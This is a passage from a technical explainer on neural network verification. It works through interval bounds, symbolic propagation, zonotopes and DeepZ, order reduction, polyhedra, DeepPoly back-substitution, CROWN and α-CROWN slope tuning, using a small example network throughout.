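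Both effects appear in the toy network. The ReLUs x5, x6 and x10 are unstable, so they become new symbols s5, s6 and s10, each in [0, 2]. Then x9 = s5 + s6, and in the difference x11 − x12 the symbol s10 cancels, leaving s5 + s6 + 1. Its range is [1, 5], the same range that plain intervals give when the last layer is folded. The error at x7 remains because the symbols s5 and s6 don't capture their shared dependence on the inputs x1 and x2.

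Yang and colleagues have an even plainer case, a network with output ReLU(2x + 3y) − ReLU(x − y).

- For x in [4, 6] and y in [3, 4], both ReLUs stay on. The output is x + 4y, and symbolic propagation gives the exact range [16, 22], against [14, 24] from plain intervals.
- For x in [4, 6] and y in [4.5, 5], the second ReLU is unstable. Symbolic propagation gives [20, 27], but so do plain intervals, and the true range is [21.5, 26].

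How much symbolic propagation helps therefore depends on how many ReLUs are stable. Its gains compound, because tighter bounds prove more ReLUs stable, which preserves more expressions in later layers. In Yang and colleagues' network with six layers of 100 neurons, when only pixels of at least 0.9 could brighten, plain intervals determined the state of 289 of the 600 ReLUs on one image, while symbolic propagation determined 589. When all pixels of at least 0.4 could brighten, the counts fell to 106 and 236. In the table's experiment, which allowed the same amount of brightening, symbolic propagation narrowed this network's bounds from [-1200, 1144] to [-386, 366], still far wider than Planet's.

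### Boxes inside larger verifiers

Verifiers that use finer shapes or exact search still need numerical bounds on individual neurons, and computing them with intervals takes little computation time. As Albarghouthi explains, when an interval shows that a ReLU's input never changes sign, a solver can replace the ReLU with a linear function and avoid splitting it into two cases.

Yang and colleagues measured the benefit by giving Reluplex their symbolic interval bounds before it started its search. Over 25 queries on a collision-avoidance network, the total time fell from 9.16 hours to 1.41 hours, and computing the bounds took less than a second per query. Two of the quickest queries became a few seconds slower. On another query, Reluplex reported a violating input without the bounds but reported none with them, so one of the answers must be wrong.

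DeepPoly stores an interval for every neuron alongside its linear constraints. For a ReLU, this interval alone determines whether the neuron is stable and, if not, which constraints to use. The verifier can also substitute the intervals at any layer instead of tracing a bound back to the inputs, which is faster but looser. For x7 in the toy network, substituting the intervals of x5 and x6 gives an upper bound of 4, while tracing the bound back gives 3. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network* presents GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors that combines interval analysis with this tracing. GPUPoly matches DeepPoly's precision and runs faster on most networks.

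Intervals can even give tighter bounds than a finer shape. Rump and Kashiwagi square a number between 1 and 3, written as 2 + ε, where the noise symbol ε lies between -1 and 1. The square is 4 + 4ε + ε², and the standard rule replaces ε² with a new symbol that also lies between -1 and 1, which gives the range [-1, 9]. Plain intervals give [1, 9], which is exact. The difference matters if the next step is a division, because only the first range contains zero. Their software therefore stores an interval with every such expression and uses both to bound the next operation.

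## Zonotopes: shared noise symbols that keep track of dependence

Interval bounds loosen because interval analysis treats each layer's inputs as independent. In a zonotope, all neurons are weighted sums of the same noise symbols, so two neurons that depend on one input both include that input's symbol. Affine layers therefore lose no precision, and all the looseness comes from the activation functions. Each unstable ReLU also adds a symbol that the analysis has to track through later layers.

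### Centre and generator matrix

Suppose a layer has n neurons and the verifier uses p noise symbols. The equations for the neurons fit into one line,

x = c + Gε, with every εj in [-1, 1],

where the centre c is a list of n numbers and G is a matrix with n rows and p columns. Row i holds the coefficients of neuron i, and column j is the generator of εj. AI2's hexagon has the centre (1, 2) and the generators (½, ½), (½, 0) and (0, ½). Kopetzki, Schürmann and Althoff, in *Methods for Order Reduction of Zonotopes*, build the shape one generator at a time. The first generator stretches the centre into a line segment, the second sweeps the segment into a parallelogram, and so on.

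Since neuron i differs from ci by at most the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, its range is

ci ± Σj |Gij|.

The same argument gives the range of any weighted sum v·x of the neurons. The coefficient of εj in the sum is v·gj, where gj is generator j, so the range is v·c ± Σj |v·gj|. Both ranges are exact for the zonotope.

An affine layer turns c + Gε into

W(c + Gε) + b = (Wc + b) + (WG)ε,

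so the new centre is Wc + b and the new generator matrix is WG. The symbols stay the same, and the new zonotope is exactly the image of the old one. After two layers the matrix is W2W1G, so terms of opposite sign cancel before the verifier takes any absolute values, as in symbolic propagation.

Shared symbols also help in residual networks, where a layer adds its input x to a computed value f(x). The verifier adds the two expressions symbol by symbol. If x and f(x) were independent, it would have to keep both sets of generators, as Kopetzki and colleagues do when adding two unrelated zonotopes. For f(x) = −x, adding symbol by symbol gives exactly 0, while keeping both sets of generators gives a zonotope twice as wide as that of x.

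### Few numbers, trillions of faces

Althoff, Stursberg and Buss (2009), in *Computing Reachable Sets of Hybrid Systems Using a Combination of Zonotopes and Polytopes*, show how many faces a list of generators can describe. In n dimensions, n − 1 generators span each face, and an identical face lies on the opposite side. The number of faces is therefore at most

2·C(p, n − 1),

where C(p, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of p. The hexagon has p = 3 and n = 2, which gives 6.

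With 100 generators in ten dimensions, the formula gives 2·C(100, 9), or about 3.8 trillion, faces. Storing the zonotope as a centre and generators takes 1,010 numbers. Storing it as a polyhedron, with one inequality of 11 numbers for each face, would take about 42 trillion.

### The DeepZ rule for ReLU

Most zonotope verifiers build on a ReLU rule that is much simpler than the one in AI2. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) introduced this rule along with the verifier DeepZ. Let x be the input to a ReLU, and let [l, u] be the range of x computed from the zonotope. The rule loses no precision on a stable ReLU, because it treats such a ReLU the same way symbolic propagation does.

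If l < 0 < u, the points (x, ReLU(x)) form a line with a bend at 0, which no affine expression in x can match. The rule therefore adds a new noise symbol:

y = λx + m + h·εnew.

For each x, the output y can lie anywhere within h of the line λx + m. The points (x, y) fill a parallelogram with vertical sides at x = l and x = u and two sides of slope λ. The parallelogram must contain the bent line.

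Take a slope λ between 0 and 1. The difference ReLU(x) − λx is smallest at the bend, where it is 0, so the lower side of the parallelogram is y = λx. The difference is largest at one of the two ends, where it equals −λl (on the left) or (1 − λ)u (on the right). The parallelogram must be as tall as the larger of these two values. Since −λl grows with λ and (1 − λ)u shrinks, the height is smallest where they are equal:

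λ = u/(u − l).

The height is then −ul/(u − l). With μ as half the height, the rule is

y = λx + μ + μ·εnew, where μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

Singh and colleagues prove that no other expression for y gives a parallelogram with a smaller area, provided that the rule leaves all other neurons' expressions unchanged. The area is −ul, twice that of the triangle that is the smallest convex shape containing the bent line.

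For an input in [-2, 2], the slope is ½ and μ is ½, so y = ½x + ½ + ½εnew. The output ranges over [-1, 2], although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The range includes negative values because the parallelogram's lower side is the line y = ½x, which continues straight through the ReLU's bend at 0 and is negative when x is negative.

Choosing λ = 0 would avoid the dip. The output would then be a fresh symbol ranging over [0, u], as in Yang and colleagues' symbolic propagation. But the area would be u(u − l), or 8 instead of 4 for the input range [-2, 2], and the output would no longer depend on x.

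### A smaller region can be harder to prove

The rule that minimizes the area for each neuron is not the best rule for every proof. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* that DeepZ is not monotone, so it may prove a property on one region but fail to prove it on a smaller region inside that one.

One ReLU is enough to show this. The network ReLU(x) − ½x computes ½|x|, which is never negative.

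- For x in [-2, 2], the rule gives y = ½x + ½ + ½ε2. Subtracting ½x leaves ½ + ½ε2, which ranges over [0, 1]. This is exact.
- For x in [-1, 2], write x = ½ + 1.5ε1. The slope is now ⅔, and the difference comes to 5/12 + ¼ε1 + ⅓ε2, whose lower bound is −1/6.

DeepZ therefore proves that the output is never negative on the larger interval but fails to prove it on the smaller one. The slope ½ happened to match the ½x in the next layer, and shrinking the interval changed the slope. As a result, the usual binary search for the largest perturbation size that a verifier can certify can miss the correct answer, because it assumes that if one size fails, all larger sizes fail too. Fischer and colleagues call their own search a best effort for this reason.

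### Cutting and joining in AI2

At an unstable ReLU, AI2 cuts the zonotope in two and encloses the results in a single zonotope. Gehr and colleagues work through this on their hexagon, after the affine layer y1 = 2·x1 − x2, y2 = x2 has turned it into

- y1 = ½ε1 + ε2 − ½ε3
- y2 = 2 + ½ε1 + ½ε3

The ReLU acts on y1, which lies in [-2, 2], so AI2 splits the zonotope at y1 = 0. The pieces are generally not zonotopes, so AI2 approximates each one by narrowing the range of a noise symbol. The piece with y1 ≥ 0 gets ε2 in [0, 1], and the piece with y1 < 0 gets ε2 in [-1, 0]. Each approximation includes points on the wrong side of 0. For example, the first still contains points with y1 = -1.

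Setting y1 to 0 flattens the second part into a line segment, with y2 between 1 and 3. The segment happens to lie inside the first part, so the join returns the first part. The second neuron is always positive, so its ReLU changes nothing.

The property to prove is that the second output is at least as large as the first. Their difference is 2 + ε3 − ε2 with ε2 in [0, 1], so it is never below 0, which proves the property. The bound is exact, since the outputs are equal at two of the four original points. DeepZ's rule gives a looser lower bound of -0.5 here because it replaces y1 by ½y1 + ½ + ½ε4.

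DeepZ replaced AI2's join-based rule mostly because joins are slow and usually give worse results. A join has to find a zonotope that contains two others. There is generally no best one, and the join can change the expressions of all neurons in the layer. AI2 repeats this for each unstable ReLU. DeepZ changes only one row of G per ReLU, in time proportional to the number of symbols, and can process all neurons of a layer in parallel. In Singh and colleagues' comparison on a small digit classifier, AI2 was slower and clearly less precise.

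### Sigmoid and tanh

AI2 had no rule for smoothly curved activations. DeepZ covers the sigmoid and tanh with one construction, which works for any S-shaped function f, meaning an increasing function that gets steeper up to some point and flatter after it. On an interval [l, u], such a function is least steep at one of the two ends. Let

λ = min(f′(l), f′(u)),

where f′ is the slope of f. Since f rises at least this fast everywhere on the interval, its graph stays above the line of slope λ through its left end and below the line of slope λ through its right end. These lines are the sides of the parallelogram, and the rule is

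y = λx + μ1 + μ2·εnew, with

- μ1 = ½(f(u) + f(l) − λ(u + l))
- μ2 = ½(f(u) − f(l) − λ(u − l))

The output's range is exactly [f(l), f(u)]. Singh and colleagues prove that the parallelogram has the smallest area of any with this range. Requiring an exact range for an unstable ReLU would force the slope to 0, because any positive slope puts the lower side below zero at the left end of the input interval.

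The drawback is that the slope can be very small. For a sigmoid with inputs in [-2, 2], the rule gives about y = 0.105x + 0.5 + 0.171εnew, and the new symbol accounts for 45% of the output's range. For inputs in [0, 4], the slope drops to 0.018 because the sigmoid is almost flat at the right end. The new symbol then accounts for 85% of the range, so most of the dependence on x is lost.

### The example network in full

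The toy network starts with x1 = ε1 and x2 = ε2. The first layer gives x3 = ε1 + ε2 and x4 = ε1 − ε2, both in [-2, 2]. Both ReLUs are unstable, with λ = μ = ½:

- x5 = ½ + ½ε1 + ½ε2 + ½ε3
- x6 = ½ + ½ε1 − ½ε2 + ½ε4

The next layer adds and subtracts these two:

- x7 = 1 + ε1 + ½ε3 + ½ε4, in [-1, 3]
- x8 = ε2 + ½ε3 − ½ε4, in [-2, 2]

The symbol ε2 cancels in x7, which lowers the upper bound from 4 with intervals to 3 with zonotopes. The true maximum is 2. The remaining error comes from ε3 and ε4, which allow both ReLUs to lie on the upper sides of their parallelograms at once.

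In reality x7 is never negative, so its ReLU does nothing. But the zonotope's range for x7 starts at -1, and DeepZ has to treat this ReLU as unstable, with λ = ¾ and μ = ⅜. For x8, λ and μ are ½ again:

- x9 = 1.125 + 0.75ε1 + 0.375ε3 + 0.375ε4 + 0.375ε5, in [-0.75, 3]
- x10 = 0.5 + 0.5ε2 + 0.25ε3 − 0.25ε4 + 0.5ε6, in [-1, 2]

The outputs are

- x11 = x9 + x10 + 1 = 2.625 + 0.75ε1 + 0.5ε2 + 0.625ε3 + 0.125ε4 + 0.375ε5 + 0.5ε6, in [-0.25, 5.5]
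- x12 = x10, in [-1, 2]

Subtracting x12 from x11 removes everything that came from x10:

x11 − x12 = 2.125 + 0.75ε1 + 0.375ε3 + 0.375ε4 + 0.375ε5.

This lies in [0.25, 4], so the network always predicts the first label and the property holds. The cancellation happens automatically with zonotopes, whereas the interval proof required combining the last layer with the property beforehand.

But the lower bounds are worse than those from intervals. Intervals give x11 a lower bound of 1, which is exact, while the zonotope gives only -0.25 because of the dips at x5, x6, x9 and x10. The proof's margin is also smaller, 0.25 instead of 1.

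Like Rump and Kashiwagi's software, verifiers often store an interval next to each expression, and they can then keep the better of the two bounds at every neuron. The intervals show that x5 and x6 are at least 0, so x7 is too, and its ReLU is stable after all. The combination gives these ranges:

| Quantity | Intervals | Zonotope | Both together | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x5, x6, x10, x12 | [0, 2] | [-1, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
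| x7 | [0, 4] | [-1, 3] | [0, 3] | [0, 2] |
| x9 | [0, 4] | [-0.75, 3] | [0, 3] | [0, 2] |
| x11 | [1, 7] | [-0.25, 5.5] | [1, 5.5] | [1, 5] |
| x11 − x12 (last layer folded) | [1, 5] | [0.25, 4] | [1, 4] | [1, 3] |

The final check also needs the intervals. Once x9 equals x7, the expression for x11 − x12 becomes 2 + ε1 + ½ε3 + ½ε4, which ranges over [0, 4]. This range alone no longer proves the property, even though the expression treats one more ReLU exactly. The lower bound of 1 comes from the interval x9 ≥ 0.

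### The growing list of generators

To pass a zonotope through an affine layer, the verifier multiplies the weight matrix W by the centre and by every generator. Each generator therefore takes about as much computation as running the network on one input, whereas an entire interval analysis takes about as much as two runs.

The list of generators also grows with depth. The toy network starts with two generators and ends with six. A digit classifier whose 784 input pixels can all vary starts with 784. If it has six hidden layers of 100 neurons and every ReLU is unstable, 1,384 generators reach the output. Generators added in early layers pass through all the later layers, so in very deep networks the total work grows roughly with the square of the depth.

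Stable ReLUs add no generators. Singh and colleagues found that DeepZ takes longer with larger perturbations because they make more ReLUs unstable. To cover rounding errors, DeepZ also stores each coefficient as a narrow interval, which adds some computation but no generators.

### Order reduction

Control engineers had the same problem before neural network verifiers did. They use zonotopes to enclose all the states a machine can reach, and each time step may add generators. They handle this with order reduction, which replaces a zonotope with a larger one that has fewer generators. A zonotope's order is the number of generators divided by the number of dimensions, p/n.

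The box method, as Kopetzki and colleagues describe it, keeps some generators and encloses the rest in an axis-aligned box, which needs only n generators, one along each axis. It scores each generator by the sum of the absolute values of its entries minus the largest of them, and encloses those with the lowest scores. A generator along an axis scores 0 and fits into the box without loss. A long diagonal generator scores high, so the method keeps it.

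The outputs of the toy network make a good test. In the plane of x11 and x12, their generators and scores are:

| Symbol | Generator | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ε1 | (0.75, 0) | 0 |
| ε2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| ε3 | (0.625, 0.25) | 0.25 |
| ε4 | (0.125, -0.25) | 0.125 |
| ε5 | (0.375, 0) | 0 |
| ε6 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

To go from order 3 to order 2, the method keeps ε2 and ε6 and replaces the other four with a box. Adding up the absolute values of their entries gives the box radii of 1.875 and 0.5. The ranges of x11 and x12 do not change. But ε3 and ε4 no longer link the two outputs, so the range of x11 − x12 widens from [0.25, 4] to [-0.25, 4.5] and the proof fails.

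This loss was avoidable. The generators of ε1 and ε5 are parallel, and so are those of ε2 and ε6, so merging each pair into one longer generator also leaves four generators, without changing the shape. However, parallel generators are rare in a layer with hundreds of neurons.

A tilted box can do even better. Althoff's transformation method picks n of the original generators as axes and encloses the zonotope in a box along them. With the generators of ε1 and ε2 as axes, the result has two generators, (1.875, 0) and (1.5, 1.5).

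| Enclosure of the outputs | Generators | x11 | x11 − x12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | [-0.25, 5.5] | [0.25, 4] |
| Parallel generators merged | 4 | [-0.25, 5.5] | [0.25, 4] |
| Box method, order 2 | 4 | [-0.25, 5.5] | [-0.25, 4.5] |
| Tilted box | 2 | [-0.75, 6] | [0.25, 4] |
| Upright box | 2 | [-0.25, 5.5] | [-2.25, 6.5] |

The tilted box still proves the property with a third of the generators, because its diagonal axis represents how the two outputs rise together. However, it is somewhat less precise on x11.

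Finding good axes is the hard part in higher dimensions. Kopetzki and colleagues compared several methods on random zonotopes. Trying every combination of generators gave tight results, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA), which takes the directions in which the generators vary most, was fast and reliable but never the tightest. Grouping similar generators into clusters usually gave a tighter enclosure but occasionally one that was far too large, so they also tested a hybrid that runs both PCA and clustering and keeps the smaller result.

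Small losses of precision matter more in high dimensions. An enclosure that is 10% too wide in each of 20 directions has almost seven times the volume of a tight one. If a verifier reduced the zonotope at every layer to an axis-aligned box, it would be equivalent to interval analysis and have the same wrapping effect.

### Intersection and containment

Cutting a zonotope with linear inequalities usually produces a shape that is not a zonotope. This is a problem for analysing systems that switch behaviour when their state enters a certain region. Althoff and colleagues first reduce the number of generators, because the zonotope could otherwise have an enormous number of faces. They then convert it into a list of inequalities, add the new ones, and enclose the result in another zonotope. Constrained zonotopes avoid these conversions by adding equations between the noise symbols, and hybrid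 zonotopes also allow symbols that take only the values -1 and 1.

Some containment tests are easy. Every point x of a zonotope satisfies v·x ≤ d exactly when v·c + Σj |v·gj| ≤ d, which the verifier can check in one pass over the generators. Robustness needs only a few such inequalities, so the final check of a proof is quick. To test whether the zonotope lies inside a box, the verifier compares the zonotope's range in each coordinate with the box's bounds.

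Testing whether one zonotope Z lies inside another, Z′, is much harder. Z lies inside Z′ exactly when, in every direction v, it reaches no further than Z′ does. The reach of Z in direction v is

v·c + Σj |v·gj|,

and |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), so this is a ReLU network with the input v and one hidden layer. The reach of Z′ is another such network. To prove containment, one has to show that the first minus the second is never positive, which is itself a neural network verification problem.

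The test was already known to be coNP-hard. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, use this correspondence to prove that the exponent in the test's running time must grow in proportion to the dimension, assuming that 3-SAT takes exponential time. Listing all the corners of the zonotope is therefore close to the best possible general method.

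Fischer and colleagues ran into this obstacle when they tried to reuse proofs. To prove that no 2 × 2 patch of altered pixels can change the label of a 28 × 28 image, a verifier normally has to run 729 proofs, one for each position of the patch. Their method first proves robustness for a different region, such as small changes to all pixels, and stores the shape at some middle layer as a template. If the shape for a patch lies inside the template at that layer, the verifier can stop there, because the earlier proof already covers the remaining layers.

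Replacing the template with its bounding box makes the containment test feasible. If the box is too loose for the verifier to prove the property through the remaining layers, the box is shrunk, using binary search to find the largest scale at which the proof succeeds. A smaller template covers fewer patches, but a patch that doesn't fit only takes longer to verify, because the verifier finishes its proof with the original zonotope.

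## Polyhedra: the full domain and the restricted forms used in practice

The full polyhedra domain can express any linear relation between neurons, so it can exactly represent the triangle that most tightly encloses an unstable ReLU. A zonotope cannot, because it must be symmetric about its centre. Operations on general polyhedra take exponential time in the worst case, so practical verifiers keep only a few inequalities for each neuron.

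### Corners and inequalities

Cousot and Halbwachs (1978), in *Automatic discovery of linear restraints among variables of a program*, introduced the polyhedra domain for analysing ordinary software. A computer can store a bounded polyhedron as a list of inequalities or as a list of corners, and each operation of the analysis is easy in one of these forms:

- To apply an affine map, apply it to every corner.
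- To cut the shape with a linear constraint, add the constraint to the list of inequalities.
- To enclose two polyhedra in one, merge their lists of corners.

The affine map loses no precision, because the image of a polyhedron is a polyhedron. At an unstable ReLU, the verifier cuts and joins as AI2 does with zonotopes, but the cut is exact and the join is the convex hull of the two pieces. The cut requires the polyhedron's inequalities and the join requires its corners, so analysers usually keep both, which is called double description, and convert between them when necessary. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), in *PRIMA*, note that the conversion is NP-hard in general in both directions.

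The toy network has only two neurons per layer, so a person can run the full domain on paper.

1. The first affine layer sends the corners of the input square to (2, 0), (0, 2), (0, -2) and (-2, 0). In the plane of x3 and x4 they form a diamond, where |x3| + |x4| ≤ 2.
2. The ReLU on x3 leaves the right half of the diamond as it is and flattens the left half onto the segment from (0, -2) to (0, 2). This segment is already an edge of the right half, so the hull is the triangle with corners (0, -2), (0, 2) and (2, 0).
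3. The ReLU on x4 flattens the lower half of that triangle in the same way. The result for x5 and x6 is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2).
4. The next affine layer gives x7 and x8 a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 2) and (2, -2). Since x7 is never negative, only x8 needs a cut, which leaves (0, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 2) for x9 and x10.
5. The outputs x11 and x12 form a triangle with corners (1, 0), (3, 0) and (5, 2).

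At these corners, x11 is 1, 3 and 5, and x11 − x12 is 1, 3 and 3. The ranges [1, 5] and [1, 3] are exact. The full domain does better than intervals and zonotopes at step 3 because it finds the relation x5 + x6 ≤ 2.

### Why the full domain does not scale

A digit image with 784 variable pixels already defeats the list of corners, because its input box has 2^784 of them.

Working with inequalities alone does not help much, because after the verifier adds the equations y = Wx + b to its list, it has to eliminate the old variables x. Eliminating one variable pairs every inequality that bounds it from above with every inequality that bounds it from below. A single elimination can therefore turn m inequalities into about m²/4, and the first layer needs 784 eliminations.

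The tightest convex relaxation of a whole ReLU layer is also impractical to compute. With n unstable ReLUs, the layer's input shape splits into as many as 2^n pieces, one for each pattern of signs, and the verifier needs the convex hull of all of them. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, call this infeasible in practice, because computing the hull also takes exponential time in the worst case.

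Better code has made the polyhedra domain far more useful for analysing ordinary programs. Singh, Püschel and Vechev (2017), in *Fast polyhedra abstract domain*, sped up these analyses by two to five orders of magnitude. But two years later, the DeepPoly team judged the full domain impractical for networks with thousands of neurons and restricted it.

### The triangle relaxation

One restriction is to treat each ReLU on its own. Suppose the input x of an unstable ReLU lies in [l, u]. The graph of y = ReLU(x) runs from (l, 0) along the axis to (0, 0) and then up to (u, u). The hull of these three points is a triangle, with the inequalities

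y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. This triangle relaxation comes from Ehlers's work on the verifier Planet and is the tightest convex shape in the plane of x and y that encloses the ReLU.

A linear program can use these inequalities without computing any hull. It maximises or minimises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear constraints. The verifier makes every neuron a variable and takes as constraints the input bounds, the equations of the affine layers and three inequalities for each unstable ReLU. The number of constraints grows only in proportion to the size of the network. The polyhedron they describe may have an enormous number of faces when projected onto the outputs, but the solver never has to list them.

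For the toy network, the program has twelve variables. Its maximum for x11 is 5.5, at the input (1, 1) with x5 = 2 and x6 = 1. In the real network, x6 is 0 at that input because x4 is 0, but the upper line for x6, y = ½x4 + 1, allows any value up to 1.

Each linear program gives only one bound. The verifier must also know l and u before it can construct the triangles, and looser values give larger triangles. It can compute tight values by solving two linear programs for each neuron, layer by layer, but this is slow in a network with thousands of neurons. Verifiers therefore often compute l and u with a faster method and use the solver only for the output.

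### DeepPoly's two inequalities

DeepPoly avoids linear programs altogether. It stores four things for each neuron y:

- a lower expression L and an upper expression U, both affine in earlier neurons, with L ≤ y ≤ U
- a lower and an upper number, which bound y over the whole region

For an affine layer, L and U are both the layer's own formula, so the bounds are exact. For a stable ReLU, both are x or both are 0. For an unstable ReLU, U is the upper side of the triangle, but L must be a single line. Singh and colleagues prove that any line y = αx with α between 0 and 1 is a sound lower bound. If x is negative, αx is at most 0, and if x is positive, αx is at most x.

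Keeping both lower sides of the triangle would multiply the number of lower expressions in the next affine layer. In the toy network, two lower expressions each for x5 and x6 would give four for x7 = x5 + x6. A neuron that adds up p such ReLUs would have 2^p.

DeepPoly sets α to 0 or 1, whichever gives the enclosure a smaller area. The lower line y = 0 (α = 0) gives a triangle of area ½u(u − l), and y = x (α = 1) gives one of area ½(−l)(u − l), so DeepPoly uses y = 0 when u ≤ −l and y = x otherwise. Slopes between 0 and 1 never give a smaller area, because the area changes linearly with α and so is smallest at one end.

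For an input in [-1, 3], the areas are 6 and 2, so DeepPoly takes y = x. It also stores -1 as the numerical lower bound, even though a ReLU output is never negative. Singh and colleagues require the stored bounds to contain every value that the expressions L and U allow, and y ≥ x allows -1. Their later steps rely on this requirement.

DeepPoly also handles max pooling, a layer that outputs the largest number in each patch. If one input always exceeds the others, DeepPoly sets the output equal to that input. Otherwise, the output's lower bound L is the input with the highest lower bound, and its upper bound U is the constant equal to the highest upper bound in the patch.

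### Back-substitution

The numbers l and u come from back-substitution. To find an upper bound for a neuron, the verifier

1. starts from the neuron's expression in terms of the previous layer,
2. replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient by its U, and each with a negative coefficient by its L,
3. collects the terms and repeats step 2 one layer further back,
4. stops when only network inputs remain, and puts in their extreme values.

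For a lower bound, L and U swap places. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* describes the same procedure and lists DeepPoly among the most widely used certifiers based on abstract interpretation.

In the toy network, x3 and x4 both lie in [-2, 2]. The two areas are equal, so DeepPoly takes the lower line y = 0:

0 ≤ x5 ≤ ½x3 + 1
0 ≤ x6 ≤ ½x4 + 1

Then x7 = x5 + x6 is at least 0 and at most ½x3 + ½x4 + 2, which simplifies to x1 + 2, so it is at most 3. Since x7 is never negative, its ReLU is stable and x9 = x7. For x8 = x5 − x6, the upper bound is ½x3 + 1, which is at most 2, and by symmetry the lower bound is −2. So 0 ≤ x10 ≤ ½x8 + 1.

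The upper bound for x11 now goes all the way back:

x11 = x9 + x10 + 1
≤ x7 + ½x8 + 2
= 1.5·x5 + 0.5·x6 + 2
≤ 0.75·x3 + 0.25·x4 + 4
= x1 + ½x2 + 4
≤ 5.5

The lower bound is 1, since x9 and x10 are never negative. To check the property, DeepPoly back-substitutes the difference x11 − x12 = x9 + 1. The result is at least 1 and at most x1 + 3, so the difference lies in [1, 4] and the property holds with its true margin of 1.

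The bound would be looser if the verifier worked forwards and kept a finished bound in terms of the inputs for every neuron. It would have x9 ≤ x1 + 2 and x10 ≤ ¼x1 + ¼x2 + 1.5, and adding these gives x11 ≤ 6. The extra ½ comes from x6, which raises x7 and lowers x8. The forward bound for x9 uses the highest value of x6, while the bound for x10 uses the lowest. Going backwards, the verifier first adds up the coefficients of x6, which come to +½, and then needs only the upper expression for x6.

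*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) describes how GPUPoly also computes a candidate bound at each layer during back-substitution by plugging in that layer's stored numeric bounds. For x11, every candidate is 6 until back-substitution reaches the input layer. A looser candidate can still be enough to show that a ReLU is stable.

Step 4 also works for other input regions. When each input varies separately, it uses the same centre-and-radius rule as intervals. If the inputs together can move a Euclidean distance of up to ε, the radius is ε times the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. For inputs within distance 1 of the origin, x1 + ½x2 + 4 is at most 4 + √1.25, or about 5.12. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) uses a general form of this rule with DeepPoly's back-substitution on networks that encode data for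 noisy channels.

This takes more computation than intervals do. To bound all n neurons of a layer, the verifier works back through every earlier layer, multiplying n × n matrices at each one, and it repeats this for each new layer. With m layers, the total time is of the order of m²n³. For ten layers of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs, running the network once takes 10 million multiplications, while computing the upper bounds takes about 45 billion. DeepZ's computation is of the same order when most ReLUs are unstable.

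The neurons of a layer don't depend on one another during the analysis, so a graphics processor can compute their bounds in parallel. The verifier can also save time by running full back-substitution for only some neurons.

### CROWN and the choice of lower line

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, arrived at nearly the same method as DeepPoly from a different starting point. Their verifier, CROWN, bounds the network's output between two linear functions of its input and computes the coefficients backwards, layer by layer. For ReLUs it uses the same upper line as DeepPoly and the same choice between y = 0 and y = x for the lower line. The two methods are therefore mathematically equivalent except when u = −l, where CROWN takes y = x.

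Exact ties should be very rare in trained networks, but the toy network starts with two of them. With CROWN's choice, the lower bound for x7 is x3 + x4 = 2·x1, which can be -2. The ReLU on x7 now looks unstable, and the range of x8 widens to [-3, 3]. The final ranges are [-3, 6] for x11 and [-1, 4] for x11 − x12, so the proof fails. Both lower lines enclose the same area, yet only one of them gives a proof. (Adding the plain fact that ReLU outputs are never negative would repair it, as it did for zonotopes.)

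Area is thus only a rule of thumb, but it seems to be a good one. Zhang and colleagues compared it with the rule in Fast-Lin, an earlier verifier whose lower line is parallel to the upper line, with slope u/(u − l). When each pixel could vary independently, CROWN certified perturbations that were on average 26% larger on a seven-layer classifier of colour photographs and 21% larger on a four-layer digit classifier.

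DeepPoly and CROWN bound sigmoids differently. When the input range includes both signs, DeepPoly uses the same two parallel lines as DeepZ. CROWN's upper line starts at the curve's left end and is tangent to the curve further right, while its lower line starts at the right end and is tangent further left. For inputs in [-2, 2], DeepPoly's lines have slope 0.105 and lie 0.34 apart, while CROWN's have slope 0.204 and lie about 0.055 apart. But CROWN's lines allow outputs from 0.065 to 0.935, slightly beyond the sigmoid's true range of 0.119 to 0.881.

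### Tuning the slopes by gradient

Every slope α in [0, 1] is sound, so a verifier can search for the slopes that give the best bound. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method, now known as α-CROWN.

Consider ReLU(x) − ½x for x in [-1, 2], which DeepZ could not prove nonnegative. With the lower line y = αx, the difference is at least (α − ½)x, and the verifier puts in the worst x:

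| Slope α | Used by | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | -1 |
| 1 | DeepPoly, CROWN | -½ |
| ⅔ | DeepZ, Fast-Lin | -⅙ |
| ½ | α-CROWN, after tuning | 0 |

For slopes α above ½, the lower bound is ½ − α, so its derivative with respect to α is −1. Gradient ascent from α = 1 therefore lowers α towards ½, where the bound is exact.

A real network has one slope for every unstable ReLU. Back-substitution consists of matrix products and choices by sign, so the same software that trains networks can compute the derivatives of the bound with respect to all slopes at once. After each gradient step, the verifier moves any slope outside [0, 1] back to the nearest endpoint. It can stop after any step because the bound is valid at every step.

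If l and u are fixed, the best slopes give exactly the same bound as the linear program over the triangle, which keeps both lower sides, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. Any bound that follows from a linear program's constraints is a weighted combination of them. Combining the two lower sides with weights 1 − α and α gives y ≥ αx, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing a slope for each ReLU.

Gradient search may miss the best slopes, but α-CROWN can still beat the linear program because the slopes also affect l and u in later layers. This happens in the toy network if the search starts from CROWN's slopes. Back-substitution then gives x8 in [-3, 3] and x11 ≤ 6, and a linear program built on these ranges also gives 6. Lowering the slopes of x5 and x6 from 1 to ½ gives x8 ≤ x2 + 1, which narrows the range of x8 to [-2, 2]. This shrinks the triangle for x10 and lowers the bound for x11 to 5.5. A linear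 program can't make this improvement on its own, because treating l and u as variables would make the problem nonlinear.

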